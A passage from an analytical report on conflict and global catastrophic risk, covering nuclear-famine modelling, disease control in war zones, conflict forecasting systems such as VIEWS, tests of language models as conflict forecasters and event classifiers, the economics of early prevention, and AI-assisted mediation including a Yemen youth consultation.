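3. Less sunlight reaches the ground. Average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C after the smallest war in the study and by nearly 15°C after the largest.
4. Harvests shrink. World production of calories from the main crops falls by 7% over the first five years in the smallest war, and by as much as 50% in the largest war between India and Pakistan.
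5. Governments stop exporting food, stores run out in the first year, and each country has to live on what it produces.

The modellers simulated the climate and the harvests, but they assumed how much soot the fires would produce and that trade would end. The table shows their results for a scenario in which people eat half the grain now fed to animals and each country feeds as many people as it can. The last row is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, with attacks on China as well. The other rows are wars between India and Pakistan.

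| Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

The widely quoted figure of two billion deaths comes from the wars with 100-kiloton weapons. India put its largest test, in 1998, at about 45 kilotons, and the two countries have fewer than 500 weapons. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers it more likely that a country would use about half of its arsenal than all of it. For India and Pakistan, that would be about 180 warheads. The first three rows are therefore better guides, though their estimates still range from about 250 million to 1.4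 billion people without food.

Scientists agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether burning cities would send enough of it that high. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal affects their judgement. Even if he is right, the question of how modern cities burn would remain open.

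There is little physical evidence on how much soot a war would send into the stratosphere. The National Academies warn that past city fires may be poor guides, because building materials have changed, and that a blast can put out flames as well as start them. Rain would remove some of the soot as it rises, but nobody knows how much. Huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But they put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table. The National Academies' committee did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

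The other dispute is about how people would respond. The 2022 models left out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, all of which could save lives if farmers adopted them in time. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light, which would make matters worse.

The assumption about trade matters even more. The same calculations imply that if all trade in food stopped, with no war and no change in diet, about 5% of the world's people could not live on the food their own country produces. That is about 350 million people in the population the modellers used, more than go without food in the smallest war in the table. But if countries shared food evenly, the smallest war would leave enough for everyone. Even the largest war between India and Pakistan would leave enough if people also stopped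 wasting food and ate all the grain now used as feed. Such cooperation is unlikely, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when there was plenty of food.

The step from a crisis to nuclear use is still the least certain part of this route, because no crisis between two nuclear-armed states has ever led to nuclear use. The soot is the next least certain part.

### War and the control of outbreaks

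War makes disease harder to find and stop. Laboratories close, health workers flee, and people on the move carry infections to places where nobody is checking for disease. People who distrust the government may also hide their sick from doctors who arrive with soldiers.

Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in August 2018, among communities that armed groups had attacked for years. Health workers had a good vaccine, but they had to trace each patient's contacts, vaccinate them and watch them for three weeks. In December 2018, the election commission postponed voting in Beni and Butembo, two opposition strongholds, and gave Ebola as one of its reasons. Many residents concluded that politicians had invented the disease.

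In February 2019, attackers burned Ebola treatment centres in Katwa and Butembo, and Médecins Sans Frontières suspended its work there. In April, gunmen killed a World Health Organization (WHO) epidemiologist. New cases had been falling, but they passed 100 a week by the end of April. The outbreak lasted until June 2020, and the WHO counted 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths.

Even so, Ebola did not become a pandemic. Uganda had a handful of cases and stopped the virus from spreading. People catch Ebola mainly from the body fluids of someone who is already ill, which gives health workers time to find patients' contacts. They would have much less time with a virus that spreads through the air before people feel sick.

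Such a virus might well escape from a peaceful country too. Covid-19 spread from Wuhan, a large, peaceful city with laboratories and hospitals, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. The weakest part of the case for this route is therefore the assumption that doctors could have contained the disease in peacetime. A war zone adds to the risk only if a dangerous disease emerges there and earlier detection would have stopped or slowed it. Better surveillance is still useful because a few weeks' warning helps other countries prepare, but most of the lives it saves would otherwise be lost to ordinary outbreaks.

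### Wars that draw in great powers

A regional war can also bring larger powers into conflict when they back opposing sides. When one side starts to lose, its patron has to choose between accepting defeat and joining the fight. An accident becomes more dangerous as the patrons' own forces move closer to each other. In October 1973, when Israel was defeating Egypt, the Soviet Union hinted that it might send troops. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces.

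The most dangerous recent case is Ukraine, a middle-income country that Russia invaded in 2022. The United States and European countries have armed Ukraine, and North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia. SIPRI reports that Russia has fired Oreshnik missiles at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. These missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. All those fired so far carried conventional warheads, but an observer cannot tell which kind a missile in flight is carrying.

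However, great powers usually avoid shooting at each other. Early in the war in Ukraine, NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone because its pilots might have had to attack Russian aircraft. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought with weapons from China, France, Israel, Russia and Turkey, but none of those countries joined the fighting. The United States got involved mainly to stop it. Direct intervention is therefore the least likely step in this route to catastrophe, but a war between great powers could involve far more nuclear weapons than India and Pakistan have.

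### Protecting poorer countries from a global shock

Events elsewhere can also harm poorer countries. A nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a breakdown in trade could make food scarce everywhere, and families that already spend most of their income on food would be least able to cope.

In the famine models, cooling does the most damage to northern farms, which complicates the question of who would die. After the war that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, if people keep their livestock as usual, the food available in Year 2 falls by 83% in Russia, 64% in China and 62% in the United States, but by only 2% in India. It rises in Pakistan, though the models leave out the physical destruction from the war.

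But these figures assume that no country can buy food abroad. In practice, rich countries would try to outbid poor ones for whatever food was for sale, while exporters such as Russia and the United States would probably keep their grain. Import-dependent countries in Africa and the Middle East would be in great danger even if their own harvests did not fall. After a moderate shock, most deaths would probably be in poor importing countries. After the largest war in the table, most countries, rich or poor, could feed less than a quarter of their people.

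A much smaller shock in 2022 caused harm by disrupting trade, without a failed harvest. Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's main ports, and the UN's food price index reached a record high in March. The UN and Turkey then mediated an agreement that allowed ships to carry almost 33 million tonnes of grain and other food out of Ukraine over the following year. The agreement limited the harm to people far from the fighting, even though the war continued.

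Poorer countries can prepare in similar ways. Governments can store grain, agree with neighbours to keep trade open, and build systems that quickly get food or cash to people who need it. These measures reduce the number of people who die if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption happens, though they don't make either less likely. They are also useful in an ordinary drought. AI tools that help with this work can therefore reduce the harm from a global catastrophe.

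### What preventing a crisis does to the odds

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) applies this formula to AI, but the same logic works for a chain of events. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance of a serious crisis between India and Pakistan, a 2% chance that such a crisis turns nuclear, and a 25% chance that a nuclear war causes a worldwide famine. The yearly chance of famine by this route is then:

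0.10 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If diplomacy halves the chance of a crisis, it also halves the chance of famine, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 a year. If the famine would kill 400 million people, the average yearly toll, counting years without a famine, falls from 200,000 to 100,000. Halving the number of people who would die in the famine gives the same average but leaves the chance of a famine at 1 in 2,000.

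This calculation assumes the crises that diplomacy prevents are as dangerous as those that remain, but the prevented ones may well be milder. Suppose half of all crises have a 0.5% chance of turning nuclear and the other half have a 3.5% chance, for an average of 2%. Preventing all the milder ones would halve the number of crises but cut the risk of famine by only an eighth.

No single AI tool is likely to halve the number of crises. A very good one might prevent one typical crisis in every 50, which would reduce the chance of famine by 2% and, in this example, save an average of 4,000 lives a year. But Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that military AI can leave leaders less time to think. If such systems raised the chance of a crisis turning nuclear even slightly, from 2% to 2.05%, the whole benefit would disappear.

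### Which conflicts matter for global risk

Conflicts in which nuclear-armed states might fight each other matter most for global risk. These include the standoff in Korea, the war in Ukraine, and India's disputes with Pakistan and China. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought without firearms on their border in 2020, and more than 20 died. Making one of these conflicts slightly less dangerous with an AI tool could do more to prevent a global catastrophe than ending several civil wars with one.

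The case for disease surveillance applies more widely, because a new infection could emerge in many places. Surveillance in any one war zone probably has a small benefit, but the benefit is greater where people are often in contact with animals that carry dangerous viruses and health workers cannot travel safely.

Most wars in poorer countries matter almost entirely because of the harm to the people caught up in them. Foreign governments back rival sides in Sudan, but no two nuclear powers have forces facing each other there, and ending the war would probably do little to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. But it would spare civilians from massacres like those at El Fasher and allow millions to go home, which is reason enough to act and to use any tool that helps end the war.

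## Forecasting armed conflict and acting on the forecast

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a public forecasting system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it estimates how many people will die in state-based conflict, up to 36 months ahead, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. The estimates cover whole countries and, for Africa and the Middle East, small squares on the map.

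Because these figures exclude one-sided attacks on civilians, even a perfect forecast would have left out the people massacred at El Fasher in 2025.

### From past violence to a forecast

VIEWS combines many models. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe one that they built from VIEWS's data for a forecasting competition, and it shows how such systems work:

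1. Divide the map into squares of half a degree, about 55 km across at the equator. Africa and the Middle East take up 13,110 of them.
2. For every square and month since 1990, record the deaths from fighting, along with facts such as population, natural resources, climate and earlier violence.
3. Match the conditions in each month with the deaths several months later, and train a model on these pairs. The researchers trained separate models for each distance into the future, from three to 14 months.
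4. Estimate the chance that anyone will die in a given square and month.
5. Estimate how many people will die if anyone does, using a second model trained only on cases where people died.
6. Combine the two estimates into a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each.

The models combine the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether anyone died in that location last month.

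A forecast of average deaths can mislead. Suppose a map square has a 10% chance of fighting next month, and fighting there would kill 20 people on average. The expected toll is two deaths, but the most likely toll is zero, and an aid agency needs to prepare for 20 or more. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* argues that a full range of outcomes is closer to what policymakers need, because it includes the small chance of a catastrophic escalation. Most warning systems still publish a single number instead of a range.

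VIEWS forecasts conflict deaths as counted by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). VIEWS also uses records from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an independent monitoring organisation. ACLED collects reports from news outlets, charities and governments and sorts each event into one of six types: battles, explosions, violence against civilians, protests, riots and "strategic developments", such as an arrest or a troop movement. It therefore records unrest that UCDP's death counts miss.

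Both datasets rely heavily on the news. When reporters can't reach an area or a government cuts off phone service there, recorded violence may fall even as real violence rises. A model trained on these records can wrongly treat an area with few reports as peaceful.

### Why new wars are the hardest to foresee

Past violence is the best single guide to future violence, partly because wars often restart. Recent fighting also reflects causes that nobody has measured, such as a commander's ambitions or a local feud. In addition, deaths are among the few things researchers can track by month and by small area. Figures on income or political institutions usually come once a year for a whole country and change slowly. They can help to identify a dangerous place but are of little use for predicting when fighting will start there.

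*The Currents of Conflict (2025)* tested how well a model could predict conflict from past violence alone. Given a random violent case and a random peaceful one, its model ranked the violent one as riskier 93% of the time. Only VIEWS's best combination of models did better, and only slightly. However, the model's average precision across stricter and looser alarm thresholds was just 27%. Violence is so rare at this scale that even a model that ranks cases well produces many false alarms. In Mittermaier and colleagues' data, fewer than 0.4% of squares had any deaths in an average month.

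War is hard to forecast in a country at peace because there is no recent violence for a model to learn from, and few such countries go to war in any given year. Suppose one out of 100 peaceful countries will be at war within a year. A model that flags ten countries, including the right one, has perfect recall but a precision of only 10%, so a government that acted on every warning would prepare for nine wars that did not happen.

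Some forecasters look for earlier signs in the news. ConflictForecast, a system built by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, draws on nearly six million newspaper articles as well as past violence. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a later work with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), sorts countries into 12 stages of risk. Stages 1 to 6 all look peaceful in the conflict records and differ only in their forecast risk. A country in stage 4 has a 9% chance of moving into one of the high-risk stages within three months, but only a 0.2% chance of going straight to serious violence. This usually leaves some time to act, if the forecaster can recognise the stages in between.

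Wars between nuclear-armed states are even harder to forecast because there are almost no past cases to learn from. A forecast of a country's total conflict deaths can also obscure the conflict that matters most for global risk. For example, VIEWS's estimate for Pakistan does not separate deaths in the country's insurgencies from deaths in a clash with India.

### How accurate the forecasts are

VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024, according to *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), a PRIO release published on ReliefWeb. These are the team's own figures, and the release does not compare them with the results of reusing the previous year's list. That method might do nearly as well, since the worst wars tend to last for years.

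For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan. All three figures were below the number already recorded in 2025, partly because the model allows for the chance that a war will end and partly because its forecasts tend to be low. The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled within a month as the war got worse. Forecasts that rise after violence has increased are still useful for planning relief, but less useful for prevention.

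Iran was not among the ten countries that VIEWS forecast to be deadliest. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked it, and Iran struck back. UCDP has not yet published its full count for 2026, so nobody can properly score the list. But a record of past deaths in Iran would not reveal a decision in Washington and Jerusalem to attack.

At the local level, VIEWS can identify the right area but exaggerate how far violence will spread. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol 2026) compares its forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 with what happened. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many. Schincariol's own model, which looks for past conflicts with a similar pattern in space and time, predicted eight such squares. Schincariol chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't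 show how often VIEWS makes such errors.

The fairest test is whether a model beats simple rules based on past violence. Mittermaier and colleagues' model almost always beat them in forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023. The average gain is tiny because nearly all squares are peaceful and any sensible method gets those right, but the model was clearly better in countries and years with some violence. A good forecast therefore improves on assuming that next month will resemble this one, mostly in places that are already violent.

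### Language models as forecasters

A chatbot that could forecast conflict would be much easier for a small charity to use than a system like VIEWS. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested two large language models, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 22 countries.

She first measured how much English-language news each country received per violent event or protest in ACLED's records. Myanmar got 0.29 articles per event and Israel got about 64, which is 224 times as many before rounding. She then asked the models whether deaths over a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level, giving them only the country's name and the dates. For comparison, she trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 11 facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising. Its inputs did not identify the country.

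Of the 660 test cases, 210 came from the seven countries with the least coverage: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Violence escalated in 53 of these 210 cases. Nemkova reports precision and recall, so the number of alarms can be calculated.

| Method | Alarms | Escalations caught (of 53) | False alarms | Precision |
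|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 210 | 53 | 157 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 145 | 32 | 113 | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 117 | 34 | 83 | 29% |
| Alarm if deaths are already rising fast | 63 | 21 | 42 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 with recent event counts | 70 | 21 | 49 | 30% |
| GPT-4o with recent event counts | 43 | 8 | 35 | 19% |

Llama raised an alarm in every case, so its perfect recall shows no forecasting skill. GPT-4o was more selective, but its alarms were right less often than random alarms would have been. These failures are hard to see in Nemkova's main measure, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Llama scored 0.403 and the regression 0.400, although of the two, only the regression distinguished between cases.

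The regression wasn't very good either. It flagged 117 of the 210 cases and caught 34 escalations. Picking 117 cases at random would catch about 30 on average and would match the regression roughly one time in ten, so its advantage in these countries could be luck.

The result is weaker evidence against language models than it seems, because both models date from 2024 and the regression had detailed recent data that the models lacked in the first round and got only in part in the second. A human expert who knew only the country and the month would also struggle. In the second round, Nemkova gave the models three monthly counts of violent events and protests but no death tolls, and the counts stopped before the period that the regression used.

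Nemkova blames the failure on thin news coverage, but her results don't fit that explanation well. Llama also raised an alarm in all 30 cases for Ukraine, which had more articles in total than any other country in the study. It apparently predicted that the situation in any country known for war was about to get worse, regardless of news coverage.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) later tested the same 2024 models on 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. This time the models received much more information: conflict statistics, economic data and the output of two conventional forecasting models. In the best version, the language model also had to name the main weakness in its forecast, such as conflicting sources or old data. A fixed rule then determined the remedy, such as comparing the sources or giving more weight to recent evidence.

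This raised Llama's F1 score from 0.278 to 0.379 and its recall from 39% to 68%. But violence escalated in 65 of the 310 cases, so a program that always predicted escalation would have had an F1 score of 0.347, which is higher than the first version's and only slightly lower than the best version's.

The most informative test of newer models concerns the war that began in February 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) asked five models that had finished training before the war 42 questions about 11 moments in its first days. The questions included whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and whether the United States would send ground troops. For each question, a model received the news published up to that moment and gave a probability.

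On average, the models' probabilities were 28 percentage points away from what happened, which gives a score of 0.72 out of 1. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would score 0.50. The models did best on energy and trade, at 0.79, and worst on how the war would spread and what political leaders would do, both at 0.67. On three questions about a wider war, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 and Gemini 3.1 Flash 0.42, both worse than answering 50% each time.

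These scores show some skill, but they are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues did not intend the questions as a conventional benchmark, and they did not compare the models with human experts or a simple rule. Their scoring method also rewards overconfidence, because a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a better score by answering 100% than by answering 70%. Li and colleagues also asked the models whether the conflict would become a global war. None predicted that it would, but a forecaster who always answered no would have the same record.

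The test conditions were also ideal for a language model, with as many as 1,787 articles to draw on. A local war in eastern Congo might produce only a handful of English-language reports. Newer models with good data may forecast such wars well, but none of these three studies tested that, and none included a model released after March 2026.

### Sorting reports of violence

Language models could also turn thousands of reports into the records that forecasts need. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested this on 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. The models had to classify each event as one of ACLED's six types from a short description.

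Four small general-purpose models agreed with ACLED on 65–79% of events in Nigeria and 62–70% in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi also adapted two models by training them on 81,104 African events from ACLED, and these agreed with ACLED on about 97% of events in Nigeria and 94–96% in Cameroon. Part of this improvement may come from learning ACLED's conventions, but an organisation adding to ACLED-style records would want a model to follow those conventions.

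The type of mistake matters as well as the number. Gemma 3, a small model from Google, mislabelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Mistral 7B was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise an attack on Nigerian civilians when state forces carried it out than when another group did. A human rights group that relied on Mistral would undercount abuses by the army and the police.

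Muki and Owolabi conclude, on weaker evidence, that the adapted models favour state actors about as much as the general ones do. In Nigeria, one of the adapted models applied the label "violence against civilians" to state forces 31 percentage points less often than to other groups. But its error rates for the two did not differ significantly, so most of that gap probably reflects ACLED's records of who attacked civilians. Comparing the models with ACLED cannot show whether ACLED's sources underreport attacks by the state.

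All the models in this study were small, and larger ones may do better. Still, an adapted model that runs cheaply on an organisation's own computer is a realistic option for local monitors, provided a person checks the events where a wrong label could do harm.

### What early action would be worth

Forecasts this imprecise might still be worth acting on if prevention is cheap and war is very expensive. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) models the choice between acting early to prevent a war and acting late to calm one down. Acting early costs less, but often means spending money to prevent a war that would never have happened. Waiting until a war has started avoids that waste, but by then action costs far more and much of the damage is done.

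A government that expects to be able to stop a war later has less reason to prevent it now, but ending a war is worth more if the government can then keep it from restarting. In the model, the benefits of prevention depend heavily on using forecasts systematically, because without them the policymaker cannot tell which peaceful countries are in danger.

The IMF paper simulates a policymaker who tracks a country's movement among the 12 stages of risk and can pay to improve the odds. In the simulation, prevention costs $3 per person per year, and more as the expected number of deaths rises. For a country with Pakistan's population, acting in stage 4 would cost $164 million a quarter. In the most violent stage, it would cost $9.45 billion under the paper's highest cost assumption, enough to fund a large peacekeeping force.

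Each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and as much as $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. Spending during serious violence returns $27. The returns include lives saved, fewer refugees, lower aid spending by donors and, above all, economic growth.

The result depends on an assumption about how well prevention works. The headline figures come from a scenario in which policies succeed 5% of the time, though the main text also refers to 10%, and neither number comes from an experiment. A 5% success rate would cut a 2% chance of moving to a more dangerous stage to about 1.9%. Wars in the model last so long and destroy so much that even this small reduction is worth a great deal.

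If the benefits fall in proportion to the success rate, a policy that returns $26 per dollar at a 5% success rate would still break even at about 0.2%. The claim that prevention returns more than it costs is therefore more robust than the claim that it returns 26 or 75 times its cost. But by the same arithmetic, a policy that slightly raised the risk of war would do damage worth many times its cost, and some policies that look reasonable may do that. In the paper's analysis, cuts to public spending are followed by a higher risk of conflict.

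Much of the return also comes from counting lost economic growth. If that loss is left out and policies work only 2% of the time, intervention pays for itself in just four of the 12 stages.

Mueller and colleagues offer some evidence that real policies can be this effective. When a government's budget balance improved unexpectedly by at least 1.5% of GDP, deaths from conflict fell by about 9% compared with similar countries. But achieving that improvement through grants would cost around $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya, well above the $3 in the simulation. The grants would also pay for other things, so the comparison slightly understates their value.

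The simulation also assumes that the policymaker reads the monthly forecast, chooses the best response and starts it within three months, which real governments seldom do.

### Why warnings go unheeded

In *Warning Without Response*, an article for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Monnier, Benett and colleagues explain why warnings of conflict may not lead to action. Officials are busy with crises that have already begun, and they want more certainty before spending money on one that hasn't. Nobody has agreed in advance what level of risk should trigger action or which agency should take it. Sometimes agencies lack the staff and supplies to respond quickly. And a warning that violence is likely may not explain what is driving it, so officials don't know what to do.

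They therefore recommend agreed thresholds, shared plans and flexible money that agencies can spend before a war starts. They also call for more investment in local peace committees, councils and religious leaders, who can often act sooner than foreign diplomats. However, they write that the IMF paper "found" its returns, when those returns come from a simulation that assumes officials respond promptly. The simulation can't show what prevention will achieve while the gap between warning and response remains.

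More accurate forecasts might even widen that gap. Hirblinger (2026) argues in *Preventing climate-change related conflict* that complicated systems tend to move analysis away from the people who would have to respond. A district official might receive a probability from a foreign research team, with no explanation he can check against what he knows. If nobody nearby can interpret the number, the response may be slower than with a simpler method.

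Hirblinger gives the example of a tool that forecasts violence related to water shortages. Its makers claimed 86% accuracy for an early version, but such systems are often set to predict too much conflict, and false alarms use up money and staff time. Rainfall data also don't capture a government's decision to build a dam upstream. Hirblinger favours systems that local people help to design and run, even if the technology is more basic. His argument is plausible, but he does not test whether communities with such systems respond faster.

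The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, and more than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS data from the UN's humanitarian data platform in 2025. But PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, explains that political sensitivities usually prevent the VIEWS team from finding out what role the forecasts play in decisions. The team rates the involvement of local and national organisations in the project as slight.

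PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on rules, set in advance, that would feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about releasing money to head off food crises. An automatic rule removes the temptation to wait for certainty, but it can also release money on false alarms. It therefore suits actions that do some good even if no war comes, such as stocking a clinic or paying for talks between two villages. A government could also use a forecast of unrest to plan a crackdown.

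Warnings have sometimes led to action. In late 1992, during the war in Bosnia, Macedonia's president feared that the fighting would reach his country and asked the UN for help. For the first time, the Security Council sent peacekeepers to a country before war had begun there. Around 1,000 of them watched the borders, and Macedonia stayed at peace while they were there. China vetoed an extension in 1999, and an insurgency broke out two years later. This suggests the force helped but doesn't prove it, because the war in neighbouring Kosovo had also changed the situation by then.

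The warnings about El Fasher were at least as clear. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, besieged the city from the spring of 2024. That June, the UN Security Council demanded that they stop. Researchers at Yale University used satellite images to track the siege, including the earth walls the attackers built around the city, and warned of mass killing. No outside force came to protect the civilians. The Rapid Support Forces took the city in October 2025, and the massacres followed.

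The quality of the forecast did not decide the outcome in either case. Macedonia's government wanted the peacekeepers, and a small force was enough to watch a quiet border. Protecting El Fasher would have required confronting an army determined to take the city, or putting serious pressure on its foreign backers. With a better model, the Security Council could have had a date for the assault sooner, but it already had more than a year's notice.

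## AI in mediation and peace talks

When no outside power will stop a war by force, the alternative is to help the two sides settle. In principle both should want a settlement, since fighting kills their people and destroys part of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who know this still fight, when they could agree on the same outcome in advance and avoid the deaths and destruction.

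### Why a cheaper deal may be out of reach

Suppose two armies, A and B, dispute something worth 100, such as the income from a gold field, and a war would cost each of them 10. Both think A has a 60% chance of winning. A therefore expects 60 minus 10, or 50, from fighting, and B expects 40 minus 10, or 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70, and B the rest, is better for both than war. The width of that range, 20, equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

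Now suppose A puts its own chance at 80%, while B thinks A's chance is only 50%. A expects 70 from fighting and won't take less. B expects 40, so it won't let A have more than 60. No division satisfies both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of its chances is at most 20 percentage points higher than B's.

Fearon attributes such a gap to private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own weapons and determination that the other does not. Talking would clear up an honest mistake, but each side can gain by exaggerating. If B came to believe that A had an 80% chance of winning, B would let A have as much as 90, so A has a reason to claim 80% whether or not it is true. B knows this and discounts everything A says, even when it is true.

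Two sides that agree about the balance of power may still fight because of a commitment problem. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting over it. A has a 60% chance of winning today but will have a 90% chance next year. B can therefore expect 30 points from fighting now. If B accepts a deal instead, A could reopen it next year and refuse anything below 80, which would leave B with 20 at most. A may sincerely promise not to do this, but B can't hold A to the promise. Rebels face the same problem when a government asks them to hand in their weapons.

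Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this less convincing as a cause of war, because the sides can usually take turns, pay compensation or trade one issue for another. He suspects that domestic politics is the reason when leaders treat something as indivisible. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. The sides could avoid a war by drawing lots for the throne, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

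Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs, though he considers them very important in practice. Mediation software does not change these leaders' incentives, such as the income a commander earns from a gold field. In the example, if neither leader personally bore any of the cost, the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 50–70 to exactly 60, and the slightest overconfidence on either side would leave no deal acceptable to both.

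### Which obstacles AI could ease

AI can help most when a lack of information prevents a deal. Image models can count vehicles in satellite pictures, and forecasting models can estimate how an offensive is likely to go. A neutral assessment can help even if the two sides still disagree. If it lowered A's estimate from 80% to 70%, a share of 60 would become just acceptable to both. But both sides would have to trust the source, and satellite pictures don't show morale, hidden weapons or how long a foreign backer will keep paying.

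Only the two sides can supply that kind of information. In theory, a mediator who hears each side in confidence can use it to make peace more likely, even without money, soldiers or independent knowledge. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested this theory with a computer as mediator. Two players had to share a resource, and each privately knew whether they were strong or weak. If they fought, part of the resource was lost and the stronger player took the rest.

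The computer followed the theoretically optimal rule. It received a confidential message from each player, then recommended a division or refused to mediate. Sometimes it recommended an equal split without revealing whether the opponent was weak. A strong player might accept this if he was unsure, but would hold out for more if he knew his opponent was weak.

Players were more honest with the computer than with each other, and more willing to admit weakness. But peace was no more frequent. The best rule works only if everyone tells the truth. Once even a few players lie, players do better by rejecting some of the recommendations, and enough of them did so to cancel the benefit. This computer was not a language model, but a more eloquent mediator would face the same problem.

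AI can do less about commitment. It can help observers notice a new trench or a moved artillery piece sooner, which gives the other side time to respond and makes it harder to cheat in secret. But somebody still has to punish cheating. Satellite images of the siege of El Fasher, for example, did not stop the attackers.

When the parties to a conflict are fighting over something that seems impossible to divide, a language model can quickly suggest dozens of deals that trade it against other issues. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, conflict resolution specialist Jeffrey Seul warns that AI has limits in conflicts over sacred values because it may oversimplify moral reasoning. For example, offering money for a holy site can insult the people who worship there.

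### Before, during and after the talks

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the Doha Forum asked more than 45 mediators and technology experts where AI might help. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports that mediators feel the most pressure from the number of parties involved and from scattered information. Their teams are often small, short of time and without secure analytical support. Atalan and colleagues think AI could help summarise information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor agreements. The participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation of what a party had said. The paper proposes starting small, with a pilot tool for simulating scenarios and tests designed specifically for mediation.

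Before talks begin, a mediator has to learn what people would accept, including people who will not take part in them. In June 2020, the UN envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis over two days. It was the first time an active UN mediation had used this online consultation technology. Participants answered questions about a ceasefire, the peace process and relief, and could read one another's answers without seeing names.

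*Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, published by the office of the UN envoy for Yemen (OSESGY), includes interviews with two participants in an online consultation. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, thought that anonymity had let people speak freely, though his slow connection forced him to keep reloading the page. Muna Luqman, who founded a charity, found that the questions changed too fast for her to answer most of the open-ended ones. Her larger complaint was that the peace process was designed for two warring parties and excluded everyone else. Consulting excluded people online does not give them a place in the negotiations. The UN did not secure a nationwide truce in Yemen until April 2022.

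The Finnish peacemaking organisation CMI later gave participants more time. It had helped senior politicians from Yemen's main parties write a shared vision of the country as a federal democratic republic by 2040, and it wanted to know what younger party members thought. Kufus (2026), in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*, describes the process, which he worked on as an adviser to CMI:

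1. The parties nominated politically active young members. Between January and March 2025, 150 people from 17 of Yemen's 21 governorates took part.
2. A chatbot on WhatsApp showed them the vision and asked ten open questions in Yemeni Arabic. They could reply whenever they had a connection, and about 60% of the replies were voice messages.
3. OpenAI's speech software transcribed the recordings, and the system translated everything into English.
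4. Another program, Talk to the City, grouped the replies by theme and linked each summarised argument to the participant's own words.
5. CMI's staff checked the results against the replies, then sent the findings to the participants and the party representatives.

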